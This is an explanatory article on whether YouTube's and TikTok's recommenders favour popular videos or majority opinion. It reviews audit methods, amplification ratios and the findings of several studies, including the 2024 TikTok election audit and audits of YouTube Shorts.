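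*User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a form of collaborative filtering recommended only films from the most popular group to every user, whatever their taste.

Mainstream bias could affect political minorities, but "mainstream" in this research means having tastes that many other users share, not holding the majority opinion. A 40% minority in a large country includes millions of people, so a recommender has plenty of similar viewers to learn from. The bias is more likely to affect supporters of a tiny party, or people who follow politics in a language with few speakers. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* describes a training method that reduced the bias by taking account of how well the model served each user, which made the quality of recommendations more even.

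### Which outcome should we expect?

If everyone sees the same ranking and no video has a head start, the side with the higher value of this product should take the lead:

strength of a side's top video = number of supporters × engagement per supporter × share of that engagement that goes to the top video

The majority has more supporters, but the minority can make up for this with more engagement per supporter, fewer videos to divide that engagement among, or both. For example, suppose a 40% minority is 1.2 times as engaged per supporter as the majority. If the minority's top video got 30% of its engagement and the majority's top video got 20%, the minority's video would rank higher (40 × 1.2 × 0.3 = 14.4, against 60 × 1 × 0.2 = 12).

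| Conditions | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Shared ranking, similar numbers of videos and similar engagement | The majority's videos get more than their supporters' share of clicks |
| Shared ranking, with the majority's clicks spread over many more videos | The minority's videos gain and may take the lead |
| Shared ranking, with a much more engaged minority | The minority's videos gain and may take the lead |
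| Shared ranking, with most attention on the top video | Whichever side has an early lead tends to keep it |
| Separate rankings, with plenty of data on both groups | Each side gets roughly its supporters' share of clicks |
| Separate rankings, with little data on the minority | The minority gets worse recommendations, possibly including more generally popular videos |

Most of these models rank items by accumulated clicks, whereas YouTube's rankers have predicted how a particular viewer will respond to a video. The table therefore shows what could happen on YouTube, but any effect there may be much larger or smaller. The effect may also vary between viewers. The recommender has little information about the politics of someone with no watch history, so that person's recommendations should be closer to a shared ranking than those of someone who has watched political videos for years. The same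 recommender could therefore favour the majority's opinion for a new viewer and the minority's for a regular viewer who holds it.

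## How can a study test whether recommendations favour the majority?

To find out which of these outcomes occurs on YouTube, a researcher has to record recommendations and compare them with a baseline. A common way to express the comparison is an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = a group's share of recommendations ÷ its share of the baseline

A ratio above one means that the group's share of recommendations is larger than its share of the baseline. Suppose a party won 40% of the votes at the last election. Videos that support it make up 20% of party-political uploads, 50% of the views of such videos, and 35% of the recommendations.

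| Baseline | Party's share | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 40% | 35 ÷ 40 = 0.875 | Do recommendations match how people voted? |
| Uploads | 20% | 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75 | Does the party get more recommendations than it would if YouTube picked uploads at random? |
| Views | 50% | 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7 | Does the party get more recommendations than its current audience would suggest? |

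Depending on the baseline, someone could use these figures to argue that YouTube boosts the party or that it suppresses it, without making an arithmetic error. Even the vote baseline can't show whether recommendations favour majority opinion on a particular question, such as a new tax. That would require a poll about the tax as the baseline.

Both shares must also refer to the same kind of video. If an audit collects 600 entertainment recommendations and 400 party-political ones, and 140 of the 400 support one party, that party has 35% of the party-political recommendations but only 14% of all recommendations. Dividing 14% by the party's 40% share of the vote gives 0.35, which looks like severe suppression, but most of the shortfall reflects the majority's taste for entertainment, which has displaced every party's videos to the same degree.

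Ratios are hard to compare between large and small groups. A side with 60% of the baseline can't have a ratio above 1.67, even if it gets every recommendation, while a party with 2% could reach 50. A small party's ratio can also depend on a few videos. If it has 1% of the vote, 12 of the 400 party-political recommendations are enough for a ratio of 3. Reporting the shares as well as the ratio therefore helps.

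Even a well-chosen ratio from one issue can't show that a recommender favours the majority. If 60% of people support the tax and videos in favour of it get 75% of recommendations, the recommender may favour the majority, or it may favour the left. A better test would use many issues, with the left in the majority on some and the right on others. If the majority side gets the higher ratio in both groups of issues, political leaning is a much less likely explanation.

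Comparing countries with different majorities can also help, but the available videos differ too. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) point out in *WEIRD Audits?*, a review of 176 audits of online platforms, that the same algorithm can give different results in different countries because the available content differs. They found that research focuses heavily on the United States and on English. A lean towards one party found in US recommendations may not appear in a country with six parties.

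### Measuring popularity in recommendations

The simplest measure of popularity bias is the average number of views of the recommended videos, but a single hit can dominate it. If nine recommended videos have 10,000 views each and a tenth has 100 million, the average is about 10 million, which is far from the view count of any of them.

Taking the logarithm of each view count before averaging reduces this problem. On a base-10 scale, each extra point means ten times as many views. The nine small videos score 4 and the hit scores 8, so the mean is 4.4, or about 25,000 views.

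Researchers can calculate mean log views at each depth, the number of recommendations followed since the seed video. If the mean rises with depth, following recommendations leads to more popular videos. This may not be evidence of bias, because almost any video that people watch will be more popular than a seed with 500 views. An audit should therefore start from both popular and obscure seeds, and compare the results with a baseline such as other videos on the same subject. It should also record each video's views when YouTube recommends it, since the recommendation may increase them later.

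The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a recommender divides recommendations among videos. It is zero if every video gets the same number and close to one if a single video among many gets them all. For n videos, arranged from the least to the most recommended, with xᵢ recommendations for the i-th video:

Gini coefficient = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σ xᵢ)

If four videos get 10, 10, 20 and 60 recommendations, the Gini coefficient is 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4. If the researcher also counts four videos that got none, it rises to 560 ÷ 800 = 0.7, although the recommendations are the same. An outside researcher rarely knows how many videos YouTube could have recommended, so Gini coefficients from audits with different lists of videos aren't comparable. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the most recommended videos were already popular.

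None of these measures involves politics, so a study of majority opinion also has to record which side each video takes.

### Holding views constant

Suppose an audit finds that videos supporting the majority's side get more recommendations. They may get them simply because they have more views. A regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, can help to separate the two explanations. A basic version is:

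log-odds of recommendation = a + b × side + c × log(views)

Here, side is 1 if a video supports the majority's position and 0 if it opposes it. The coefficient b shows how much more or less likely the recommender is to show a majority-side video than an opposing one with the same number of views. If b is close to zero, a video's side adds little to what its views already predict. The recommender might still favour the majority if it favours videos with more views and majority-side videos tend to have more of them.

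The feedback loop can hide favouritism from the regression, because earlier recommendations helped to produce those views. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, but last month YouTube showed the majority's video 20,000 times and the minority's 10,000 times. If people clicked on each video a tenth of the times it was shown, the videos have 2,000 and 1,000 views. If YouTube now divides impressions in proportion to views, the majority's video will keep getting twice as many. Views will account for the whole difference in the regression, so b will be zero despite the earlier favouritism.

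Controlling for views can also suggest favouritism where there is none. Suppose both videos have 1,000 views, but the majority's video took 20,000 impressions to get them and the minority's took 10,000. A recommender that ranks videos by clicks per impression will rank the minority's higher. The regression will then show favouritism towards the minority's side, even though the recommender didn't use politics to rank the videos. Views from links on other sites would be a better control, but outside researchers can't usually see where a video's views came from.

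An audit of TikTok, whose main feed resembles YouTube's Shorts feed, shows one useful way to handle these problems. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks, with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos supporting either the Democrats or the Republicans, from channels that the researchers had matched on followers and likes. The accounts then watched whatever TikTok recommended for six days. Of the 567 accounts, 323 produced enough data.

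In 2026, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. They report that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content matching their party than Democratic accounts did (11.8% elsewhere in the paper). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side.

To test whether popularity could explain the recommendations' Republican lean, the researchers drew random samples from the videos that the accounts had seen, with each video's chance of selection proportional to its number of plays. They scored the lean of each sample from −1 (entirely Democratic) to +1 (entirely Republican). The actual recommendations scored 0.204 and the samples weighted by plays scored 0.036, so plays reproduced about 18% of the lean. The other measures, including likes, comments and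 followers, reproduced even less, and most of them predicted a slight Democratic lean.

Among videos that praised a party, plays predicted a Republican lean of 0.102, which was more than the accounts received. Among videos that attacked a party, plays predicted a lean of 0.022, but the actual lean was 0.188. The asymmetry that plays did not explain therefore came from attacks. For Democratic accounts, 14.2% of political recommendations were anti-Democratic, while 5.8% of those for Republican accounts were anti-Republican.

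These samples can't show what TikTok would have recommended from all the available videos, because they contain only videos it had recommended to the accounts. Of the videos the researchers could classify, 2,535 leaned Republican and 1,844 leaned Democratic. It is unknown whether the videos uploaded to TikTok had a similar balance.

The 2025 version also includes a regression that holds several measures of engagement constant. The odds that a recommended partisan video opposed the account's party were still 2.8 times as high for Democratic accounts as for Republican ones. However, Ibrahim and colleagues left out play counts because they were too closely correlated with other measures, so the regression doesn't fully hold popularity constant. The comparison with weighted samples is the more direct test.

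Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that likes and comments depend partly on earlier recommendations. To reduce this effect, they divided each video's likes by its plays minus its shares, which roughly estimates how often TikTok had recommended it. The estimate is rough because one share can lead to many plays or none. Samples weighted by this measure had a score of −0.009, so likes per estimated recommendation couldn't explain the Republican lean either.

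They also calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could account for the whole lean only if the difference between the parties on that measure were at least 9.4 times their difference in comments, likes, shares and plays combined. This makes ordinary popularity an unlikely explanation. But TikTok records how long people watch each video, and outside researchers don't have that data, so a large difference in watch time remains possible.

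The audit's choice of states offers some evidence on whether TikTok favours the majority, though the audit wasn't designed to test this. The New York accounts had their location set to Manhattan, which votes heavily Democratic. If TikTok favoured the local majority, Democratic accounts should have got more matching content there, but Republican accounts still got more. TikTok might instead favour the majority of its national audience, which this comparison can't test.

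### Crawls, bots and real viewers

Audits also differ in who or what watches the videos. The simplest design is a cold-start crawl, in which a browser with no history opens a seed video and follows the recommendations. Because no viewing history affects the results, a researcher can change the seed and attribute any consistent difference to it. But the crawl can't show what regular viewers see, and it may collect little political material. In Georgia, only 3.8% of the videos recommended to TikTok accounts with no political training were political, compared with about 30% for accounts trained on either party's videos.

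A study's results also depend on how it chooses the next video. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) cites a simulation in which a viewer who always accepted the next recommendation saw more and more niche content. When simulated viewers instead chose videos that suited them, the recommender reduced their exposure to niche content. A crawl that follows recommendations blindly can therefore describe the paths a recommender offers without showing which ones people take.

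Researchers can give sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers, a watch history. They can match two accounts on location, viewing times and number of videos, and vary the politics of what they watch. This separates the effect of a partisan history from many other influences, but it's difficult to make the histories differ in politics alone. In the TikTok audit, eight of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so some of the asymmetry could come from how TikTok treats audiences of independent creators. The accounts also watched every recommendation for up to ten seconds, whereas a real viewer would skip some and finish others.

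Urman and colleagues classify audits by whether they simulate a particular viewer's behaviour, because the use of bots alone doesn't show which of these designs a researcher chose. Researchers now often use automated browsers even when they aren't simulating a particular viewer.

In another design, real people follow assigned rules. A researcher might give everyone the same seed video and tell them to click the third recommendation each time. This separates the recommender's response to a person's real history from the choices the person would otherwise make during the session. However, the design can't identify which part of the history caused the response. A conservative participant may get conservative videos because of their politics, or because of their age, region or liking for one presenter.

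In a browsing panel, volunteers let software record what they do online. If it records how they reached each video, researchers can separate views that followed a recommendation from views that followed a search or an outside link. Chandio and colleagues consider browser extensions more useful than bots for understanding effects on users, because they capture more realistic behaviour. But unless the software also records the recommendations people ignored, researchers can't separate what YouTube offered from what people chose. For example, someone who clicked ten videos supporting the majority may have been offered ten such videos or 100.

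Donated data can cover a longer period. Participants download their records from a platform and give researchers a copy, which may include years of viewing on several devices. The researchers can see how a person's viewing changed, but a watch history generally doesn't list the recommendations the person didn't follow. People who agree to donate data or join a panel may also differ from those who refuse.

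A study can use replay bots to combine real viewing histories with experimental control. Several bots first watch the same videos that a real person watched. One then continues with the person's actual choices, while the others follow recommendations according to a fixed rule. Suppose 30 of the person's next 100 political videos support the majority's side, compared with 40 of 100 for a bot that always takes the first recommendation. For this viewer, following that rule would increase the majority's share by ten percentage points.

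This design separates recommendations from a person's later choices better than the others do. It can't remove the influence of past recommendations, because they helped shape the history that every bot replays. The replay may also happen weeks after the original viewing, when YouTube has new videos to recommend.

None of these designs can directly show what would happen if YouTube ignored popularity. To test that, YouTube would have to randomly assign some viewers to a recommender with no information about how many other people watched a video. Comparing their recommendations with those of other viewers would show how popularity affects each political side's share. Platforms have published some audits of their own systems, but outside researchers can't change a recommender in this way.

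### How shortcuts change the result

Audits take a lot of time and computing power, so researchers take shortcuts. Chandio and colleagues tested which of these shortcuts matter on YouTube. They trained sock puppets on one of two sets of 32 videos. The niche set contained fringe videos that averaged 25,000 views, on subjects such as the flat-earth theory. The mainstream set covered the same subjects but averaged 5.9 million views.

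Each bot then opened either a niche seed video with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with 3.8 million, and followed recommendations for ten steps. The researchers ran bots with different settings at the same time and calculated the average views of the videos recommended at each step. Even bots with identical settings got different recommendations, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation to estimate each setting's effect.

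| Settings compared | Average views of recommended videos (millions) | Estimated effect, with 95% confidence interval (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream or niche seed, after mainstream training | 10.71 / 7.78 | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Mainstream or niche seed, after niche training | 4.93 / 1.72 | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |
| Mainstream or niche training, with a mainstream seed | 7.15 / 4.94 | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
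| Mainstream or niche training, with a niche seed | 4.32 / 1.80 | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
| History cleared or kept | 12.34 / 8.47 | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) |
| Logged in or using only cookies | 9.20 / 7.72 | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) |
| Watching 50% or 25% of each video | 12.13 / 9.55 | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) |
| Depth of one or ten | 13.73 / 5.97 | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) |

Changing one seed video had a larger effect than changing the 32 videos before it. An audit that starts from popular seeds is therefore likely to find more popular recommendations, however YouTube treats political content. The depth of the crawl mattered even more. Recommendations at the first step averaged more than twice as many views as those at the tenth. But most crawls began from the same popular video, so popularity may not fall with depth in the same way from other seeds.

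Bots that cleared their history were recommended more popular videos than bots that kept it. This is consistent with the idea that a viewer with no history gets something closer to a shared ranking. It also means an audit of new accounts could overstate the popularity of what regular viewers see.

Other shortcuts made no detectable difference. Bots that only kept YouTube's cookies (small files that let a site recognise a browser) got results similar to those of bots with accounts, which cost $8 a month each. Watching only part of a video instead of all of it also made no detectable difference, and neither did loading a link's address directly instead of clicking on it.

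But some of these comparisons were too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects. The interval for watching 50% or 25% of each video runs from −3.52 million to 1.53 million views, based on four crawls with each setting. Chandio and colleagues also measured popularity, the variety of channels and the similarity of subjects, but not political leaning, and a shortcut could change the balance between parties without changing average views.

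The averages were unstable. Two sets of four crawls, both with mainstream training and the mainstream seed, averaged 7.15 million and 10.71 million views. That gap is larger than every estimated effect in the table except that of depth. It may be so large because the researchers averaged raw view counts, and a few very popular videos can distort such an average.

These results may help explain why audits of YouTube disagree. Chandio and colleagues mention two audits that reached opposite conclusions about which party its recommendations favour. The audits also differed in their seeds, account handling and watch time per video. The experiments make the seeds a more likely cause of the disagreement than watch time, but don't show that the seeds caused it.

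### Labelling political leaning

An amplification ratio also depends on how researchers decide which side a video supports. The quickest method is to give every video from a channel the same label. Ibrahim and colleagues called a TikTok channel Democratic or Republican if more than 75% of its analysed videos favoured that party. The average share was 92.5% for Democratic channels and 94% for Republican ones, so a channel label would be wrong for about 6–8% of a typical channel's videos, though some of those would be neutral rather than supportive of the other party.

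This method works less well for channels that feature several points of view. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 13 channels that missed the threshold with scores between 60% and 75%, and most were news outlets, talk shows or other journalism. Excluding such channels makes the labels more accurate but removes some of the large, established outlets that matter most for testing whether YouTube favours institutions.

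Researchers can also infer a video's leaning from its audience, for example the politics of the people who share or comment on it. But people watch and discuss videos they disagree with. In a sample of comments from the TikTok audit, 12.9% of those on Democratic-leaning videos favoured the Republicans, and 8.5% of those on Republican-leaning videos favoured the Democrats. Many other comments were neutral. Audience labels are also circular, because the recommender helps determine who sees a video. If it starts showing a neutral report mainly to conservatives, the report's label could change even though its content hasn't.

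Labelling by text avoids this problem, but simple keywords can mislead. In the TikTok data, hashtags naming Donald Trump were among the six most common on Democratic channels, which often criticised him. Full transcripts give more context, but only 22.8% of the unique videos in the audit had a transcript. Transcripts leave out images, gestures and tone of voice, so a sarcastic video could appear sincere.

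Language models can read transcripts on a scale that would be impractical for people. Ibrahim and colleagues used three models and compared their labels with those political science students gave to 500 transcripts. The table shows how often the labels matched.

| Model | Whether the video was political | Which party it supported or opposed, if any |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 91.5% | 89.0% |
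| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Majority vote of all three | 96.5% | 95.7% |

Combining the models cut the error rate for a video's stance from 9.1% with the best single model to 4.3%. However, the F1 score for stance, which reflects both missed videos and false alarms, was only 0.784, so the models were probably less accurate on some of the rarer categories than the overall error rate suggests. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so an audit that uses newer ones should measure their accuracy separately.

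Random labelling errors usually make a difference between two sides look smaller. If 70% of recommendations support side A and a model mislabels 5% of each side's videos as the other's, A's measured share is 68%. With an error rate of 15%, it is 64%.

Errors that affect one side more than the other can be worse, but using the same method for the recommendations and the baseline reduces their effect. Suppose a model mistakes 10% of A's videos for B's but never the reverse. If A truly has 70% of recommendations and 50% of uploads, its measured shares are 63% and 45%, and the ratio between them is still 1.4. B's ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.67. Measuring A's uploads by hand and its recommendations with the model would lower A's ratio to 1.26.

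To test whether recommendations favour majority opinion, a study has to label each video by the position it takes on the poll question, because even an accurate party label would put Republican and Democratic videos that support the tax on opposite sides.

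## Does YouTube recommend videos that are already popular?

Several audits have followed YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next and recorded each video's view count. Most found that view counts rose along the way, sometimes steeply. The main audits of long videos date from 2018 to 2021 and tested an earlier version of the recommender, which YouTube has since changed, for instance by adding a language model that generates candidate videos. The audits of Shorts date from 2025.

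### Views along a chain of recommendations

In the Pew Research Center report *Many Turn to YouTube for Children’s Content, News, How-To Lessons*, Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018) ran 174,117 random walks through YouTube's recommendations in the summer of 2018. Each walk started from a video on one of 14,509 English-language channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. A program then followed four recommendations in a row, picking each at random from the current video's top five. It got the recommendations through YouTube's public data interface without an account, so they weren't personalised.

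*Auditing the Biases Enacted by YouTube for Political Topics in Germany* (Heuer, Hoch and colleagues, 2021) started from political videos instead. Heuer describes the method in a talk, *Rage Against The Machine Learning*. In May 2019, a bot searched YouTube for one of nine political topics that Germans had named as the most pressing in a representative poll. It opened one of the top ten results at random, watched for a random number of seconds, and clicked one of the top ten recommendations beside the video. The bot made 150 such runs, each starting in a new browser without cookies and continuing for ten recommendations.

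| Audit | Average used | Views of starting videos | Views of later recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, all walks | Mean | Just over 8 million | Nearly 30 million at the first, over 40 million at the fourth |
| Smith and colleagues, walks from a channel's newest videos | Mean | Under 2 million | Nearly 33 million at the fourth |
| Heuer and colleagues | Median | 9,500 | About 200,000 at the fifth, almost 300,000 at the tenth |

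A few extremely popular videos may have greatly raised the means in the first two rows. Seven of the 50 videos that came up most often in the walks had more than a billion views.

A more reliable figure from the same audit is that videos with more than a million views received 64% of the recommendations, so the median recommended video had over a million views. Videos with fewer than 50,000 views received only 5%. However, without the same shares for the starting videos, we can't tell how much more popular the typical recommended video was than the typical starting video.

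The choice of channels also limits what the walks can show. People who watch one large channel probably watch others, so the popular videos recommended beside a large channel's videos may just reflect what its audience watches. YouTube might recommend different videos beside one from a channel with 500 subscribers. Pew Research Center also built its list of channels partly by following recommendations, which could have left out channels that YouTube rarely recommends. This probably matters little for the largest channels, since the list already contained 95% of the 5,000 that an outside analytics company ranked as the most influential.

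The walks from each channel's newest videos began with far fewer views than the average walk but still led to very popular videos. This helps rule out the popularity of the starting video as an explanation for the result. But a new video has had little time to collect views, so almost any older video would look popular beside it.

The German audit avoids some of these problems. It started from ordinary search results and reports medians, which a few very popular videos can't distort. Likes rose similarly, from a median of 170 for the starting videos to 1,404 for the fifth recommendations.

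### The audit that found no climb

*Tubes & Bubbles* (Roth, Mazières and Menezes, 2020) reached a different conclusion. The researchers began with 684 videos. About half were popular videos found through Reddit and Wikipedia. The rest concerned the 2019 European Parliament elections and came from French and German parties' channels or from links shared on Twitter. YouTube's suggestions beside a video change from one request to the next, so the researchers requested them many times and kept only those that came up consistently, about 24 per video. They followed these to a depth of three and reached 540,000 videos.

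Roth and colleagues then divided the videos into four equal groups by view count, with boundaries at 143,000, 960,000 and 5.31 million, and counted how often recommendations led from each group to the others. Recommended videos generally had view counts of the same order of magnitude as the video they appeared beside. This tendency was strongest among the most viewed videos, which mostly led to one another. Recommendations beside little-viewed videos did not tend to lead to highly viewed ones.

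Roth and colleagues tested whether the videos recommended beside hits became popular only because they appeared there. They repeated the count with recommendations that had only just appeared, and found the same pattern.

These results and the German audit could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Views rose 21-fold over five steps, from 9,500 to 200,000, which is a factor of about 1.8 per step. Each recommended video could therefore have roughly as many views as the one before it, even though the increase over the whole chain was large.

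Even if most recommendations lead to videos of similar popularity, viewers can also move gradually towards popular videos when those rarely lead back to ordinary ones. Suppose that 10% of the recommendations beside ordinary videos are for popular ones, while only 2% of those beside popular videos are for ordinary ones. A person who starts from an ordinary video and picks recommendations at random has a 39% chance of being on a popular video after five steps and a 60% chance after ten.

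The difference may also come from the suggestions that Roth and colleagues discarded, though neither audit tested this. If YouTube fills a few places beside each video with a changing selection of popular videos, no single one would appear consistently enough for the researchers to count it, but a bot that clicks at random would sometimes land on one.

### Popular compared with what?

YouTube clearly recommends videos that are popular compared with the site's videos overall. Roth and colleagues also drew 50 videos at random from the site, which had a median of 115 views. Even the German starting videos were popular by that standard, and the tenth recommendations had about 2,600 times as many views as the typical upload.

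Exposure is a much harder test because people's viewing is also concentrated on a small number of videos. A recommender that only reproduced existing viewing would send most people to popular videos, and an audit that started from an obscure video would still record a steep rise in popularity.

These audits are good evidence that following recommendations tends to lead to videos with large audiences. They are much weaker evidence that the recommendations favour popular videos more than viewers themselves would, because none of the audits compared the recommendations with what the same viewers would have watched without them.

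Few people follow recommendations as the bots did, either. In a survey that Smith and colleagues published with their Pew walks, 81% of US adults who used YouTube said they watched recommended videos at least occasionally, but only 15% did so regularly. A viewer who accepts one recommendation and then searches for something else gets only the first step of the walk, although much of the rise in mean views in the Pew walks came at that step.

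### From politics to something else

The German walks also moved away from their original subject. Three raters, who didn't know the research question, judged a selection of starting videos, fifth recommendations and tenth recommendations on scales from 0 to 10. They watched each video for at least five minutes.

| Median rating | Starting video | Fifth recommendation | Tenth recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
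| Closeness to the political topics | 8 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Happiness evoked | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sadness evoked | 1.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

By the fifth recommendation, the typical video had almost nothing to do with the political topics. The raters agreed well about topic, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less about sadness (0.61) and least about happiness (0.44), so the increase in happiness is the least certain of the three changes. That increase was also modest.

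Heuer and colleagues had been investigating whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers. After a fatal stabbing in Chemnitz in 2018 set off far-right protests, *The New York Times* reported that YouTube was leading Germans who wanted news about the events to increasingly radical videos. The audit found no such path for its nine topics. The walks moved away from politics before they could become more extreme. The researchers acknowledge that people who seek out fringe videos might have a different experience.

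The 50 videos recommended most often in the Pew walks included 14 music videos, 11 compilations from television talent shows and similar contests, 11 videos for small children and seven collections of household and beauty tips from a single channel. None was political. The list was almost entirely entertainment, which fits a pull towards majority taste. But most of the walks probably didn't start from political videos, so this isn't evidence that YouTube led people away from politics.

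Roth and colleagues found less movement between subjects. Recommendations tended to stay in the category of the video they appeared beside, especially in music and in news and politics. But a walk of several steps can still leave the category. If 85% of the recommendations beside a political video were political, and a walk that left politics never returned, 44% of walks would still be on politics after five steps and 20% after ten. Because more than half would have left by the fifth step, the median rating in the German audit would be close to zero. A move from pensions to an unrelated political scandal might also lower that rating, although YouTube would put both videos in the same category.

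### An argument from broadcasting law

Heuer and colleagues see the drift away from politics as a legal problem. German law requires broadcasters to give important political, ideological and social groups adequate opportunity to express themselves. YouTube doesn't make the videos, but its recommender selects much of what people watch. According to Smith and colleagues, a YouTube executive put the recommender's share of viewing time at more than 70% in 2018. Heuer and colleagues therefore treat the recommender as a broadcaster in its own right, to which such rules could apply, and propose audits to enforce them.

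Heuer (2022) concludes in *Warum YouTubes KI gefährlich ist und was wir dagegen tun können* ("Why YouTube's AI is dangerous and what we can do about it") that the recommender doesn't give minorities the protection the law requires. Heuer describes the possible suppression of minority opinions as a more acute problem for democracy than filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their existing views.

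The audit doesn't support that conclusion, because the raters judged videos' topics and emotions but not which side they took. If the walks moved away from political videos equally often whichever side they started from, majority and minority opinions lost exposure equally. That might still breach a duty to give political groups adequate opportunity, since neither side gets much exposure, but the recommendations would be favouring majority taste rather than majority opinion.

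To test whether minorities fare worse, an audit would also need a baseline for each group's share of political recommendations, and the law would have to set that baseline. "Adequate" could mean a share proportional to votes or a guaranteed minimum for small groups, and the same recommendations might meet one standard but not the other.

### Do a few videos get most of the recommendations?

The Pew walks produced 696,468 recommendations of 346,086 different videos. About 28% of the videos, or close to 100,000, were recommended more than once, and together they received about 64% of the recommendations. The 50 most recommended videos received only 1.6%.

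Those 50 had an average of 456 million views when the walks first encountered them, and gained another 38.5 million on average before the last encounter. Smith and colleagues say they can't tell whether the recommendations caused this growth or popular videos would have kept growing anyway. One children's cartoon, an exception to the general pattern, had just over 34,000 views when it first came up and nearly 30 million when it last appeared a few weeks later. The recommender evidently promoted it widely before it had a large audience.

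Roth and colleagues measured the network of recommendations around each starting video by counting how many different videos a person could reach within three steps. The more views the starting video had, the smaller its network was (a correlation of −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Six participants looked at samples of the recommendations without knowing where they came from, and found those from smaller networks more alike.

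Roth and colleagues suggest that this is because YouTube has more data about popular videos. When millions of people have watched a video, the recommender can predict precisely what else they watch and suggest a narrow set of videos. When only a few hundred have, it has to suggest a wider range. If so, a political video that goes viral might end up with a smaller set of neighbours than it had when it was obscure. They didn't follow individual videos as they became popular, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

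The network around a popular starting point was smaller, but its videos linked to one another so densely that a random walk of 20 steps tended to visit more different videos than in a larger network. However, those videos were more likely to be about similar topics.

A 2021 audit by Kirdemir and colleagues examined whether YouTube's recommender favours a small subset of videos. *ACROCPoLis* (2023), a paper that proposes a way to describe fairness problems, uses the audit as a case study. The audit mapped 803,210 recommendations among 256,725 videos, in eight datasets that differed in language, topic and starting point. It gave each video a PageRank score, which is roughly the chance that someone who keeps following recommendations at random will be watching that video at any given moment. The audit found a bias towards a small set of videos, but its strength varied between datasets. PageRank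 is based on recommendations, not views, so a high score doesn't mean that a video was already popular.

Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, likewise found that YouTube recommended the same videos and channels repeatedly, and that fewer recommendations matched the original topic further along the chain of recommendations. When the video being watched came from certain channels, almost all the recommendations were for other videos from the same channel. This concentration doesn't depend on popularity, since a small channel could benefit as much as a large one.

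### Shorts

In the Shorts feed, a viewer who swipes sees whatever YouTube has put next, so what YouTube recommends is nearly the same as what people see. For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) collected 685,842 Shorts. Their 4,542 starting videos came from searches about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, and 15 general categories such as music, sport and news. From each one, a browser with no history swiped through 50 recommendations. The researchers did this with three watch times per video, of 3 seconds, 15 seconds and up to 60 seconds.

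The language model GPT-4o labelled the videos from their titles and transcripts. In both political datasets, relevance to the starting subject fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, whatever the watch time. Entertainment became the main topic immediately in the South China Sea chains and soon afterwards in the Taiwan chains. Joyful videos also became more common. On standard test datasets, GPT-4o gave the right label about 79% of the time for relevance, 85% for topic and 67% for emotion, so the emotional trend is the least certain. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the fall in relevance, because they would tend to keep the measured value above zero.

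Views, likes and comments all rose sharply after the first recommendation and then mostly levelled off. Cakmak and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these counts, so a few very popular videos can't account for the rise. In the 60-second runs, the counts also dipped at intervals after the tenth recommendation, often where advertisements or sponsored videos appeared, so some of what the browser recorded was paid placement.

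In the general dataset, the starting videos were mostly entertainment and so were the recommendations, yet view counts still rose. The shift towards popular videos therefore can't be just a side effect of moving from politics to entertainment.

Cakmak and colleagues also report that political videos in the general dataset fell from about 10% of the starting videos to nearly none of the recommendations, which they interpret as systematic avoidance of politics. But the 10% comes from the researchers' search terms, two of which were "News & Politics" and "Nonprofits & Activism". If politics makes up only 1% of what people watch on Shorts, a feed with almost no politics would be close to majority taste. Without knowing the actual share, we can't conclude from the fall that YouTube is suppressing politics.

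The jump in views was more sudden than the rise in the German audit. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared recommendations for Shorts and long videos about the South China Sea, and also found that Shorts moved sooner towards engaging but less varied content. One possible reason is that the recommendations beside a long video depend partly on that video, while the Shorts feed may give little weight to a single starting video and rely more on what most people like.

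### Does it matter how long people watch?

Cakmak and colleagues concluded that watch time makes little difference to how quickly Shorts recommendations leave a political subject. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) reached a different conclusion in a second audit, *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*. They took 1,000 starting videos on each of four subjects and had a bot swipe through 50 recommendations from each video. In one condition, the bot watched everything for 3 seconds. In the other, GPT-4o scored each title's relevance to the subject as 0, 1 or 2, and the bot watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds respectively.

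The table shows cumulative relevance, which is roughly the sum of the average scores over the 50 recommendations. The highest possible value is about 100.

| Subject | Every video watched for 3 seconds | Relevant videos watched for longer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 | 97% |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 | 151% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 | 24% |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 | 14% |

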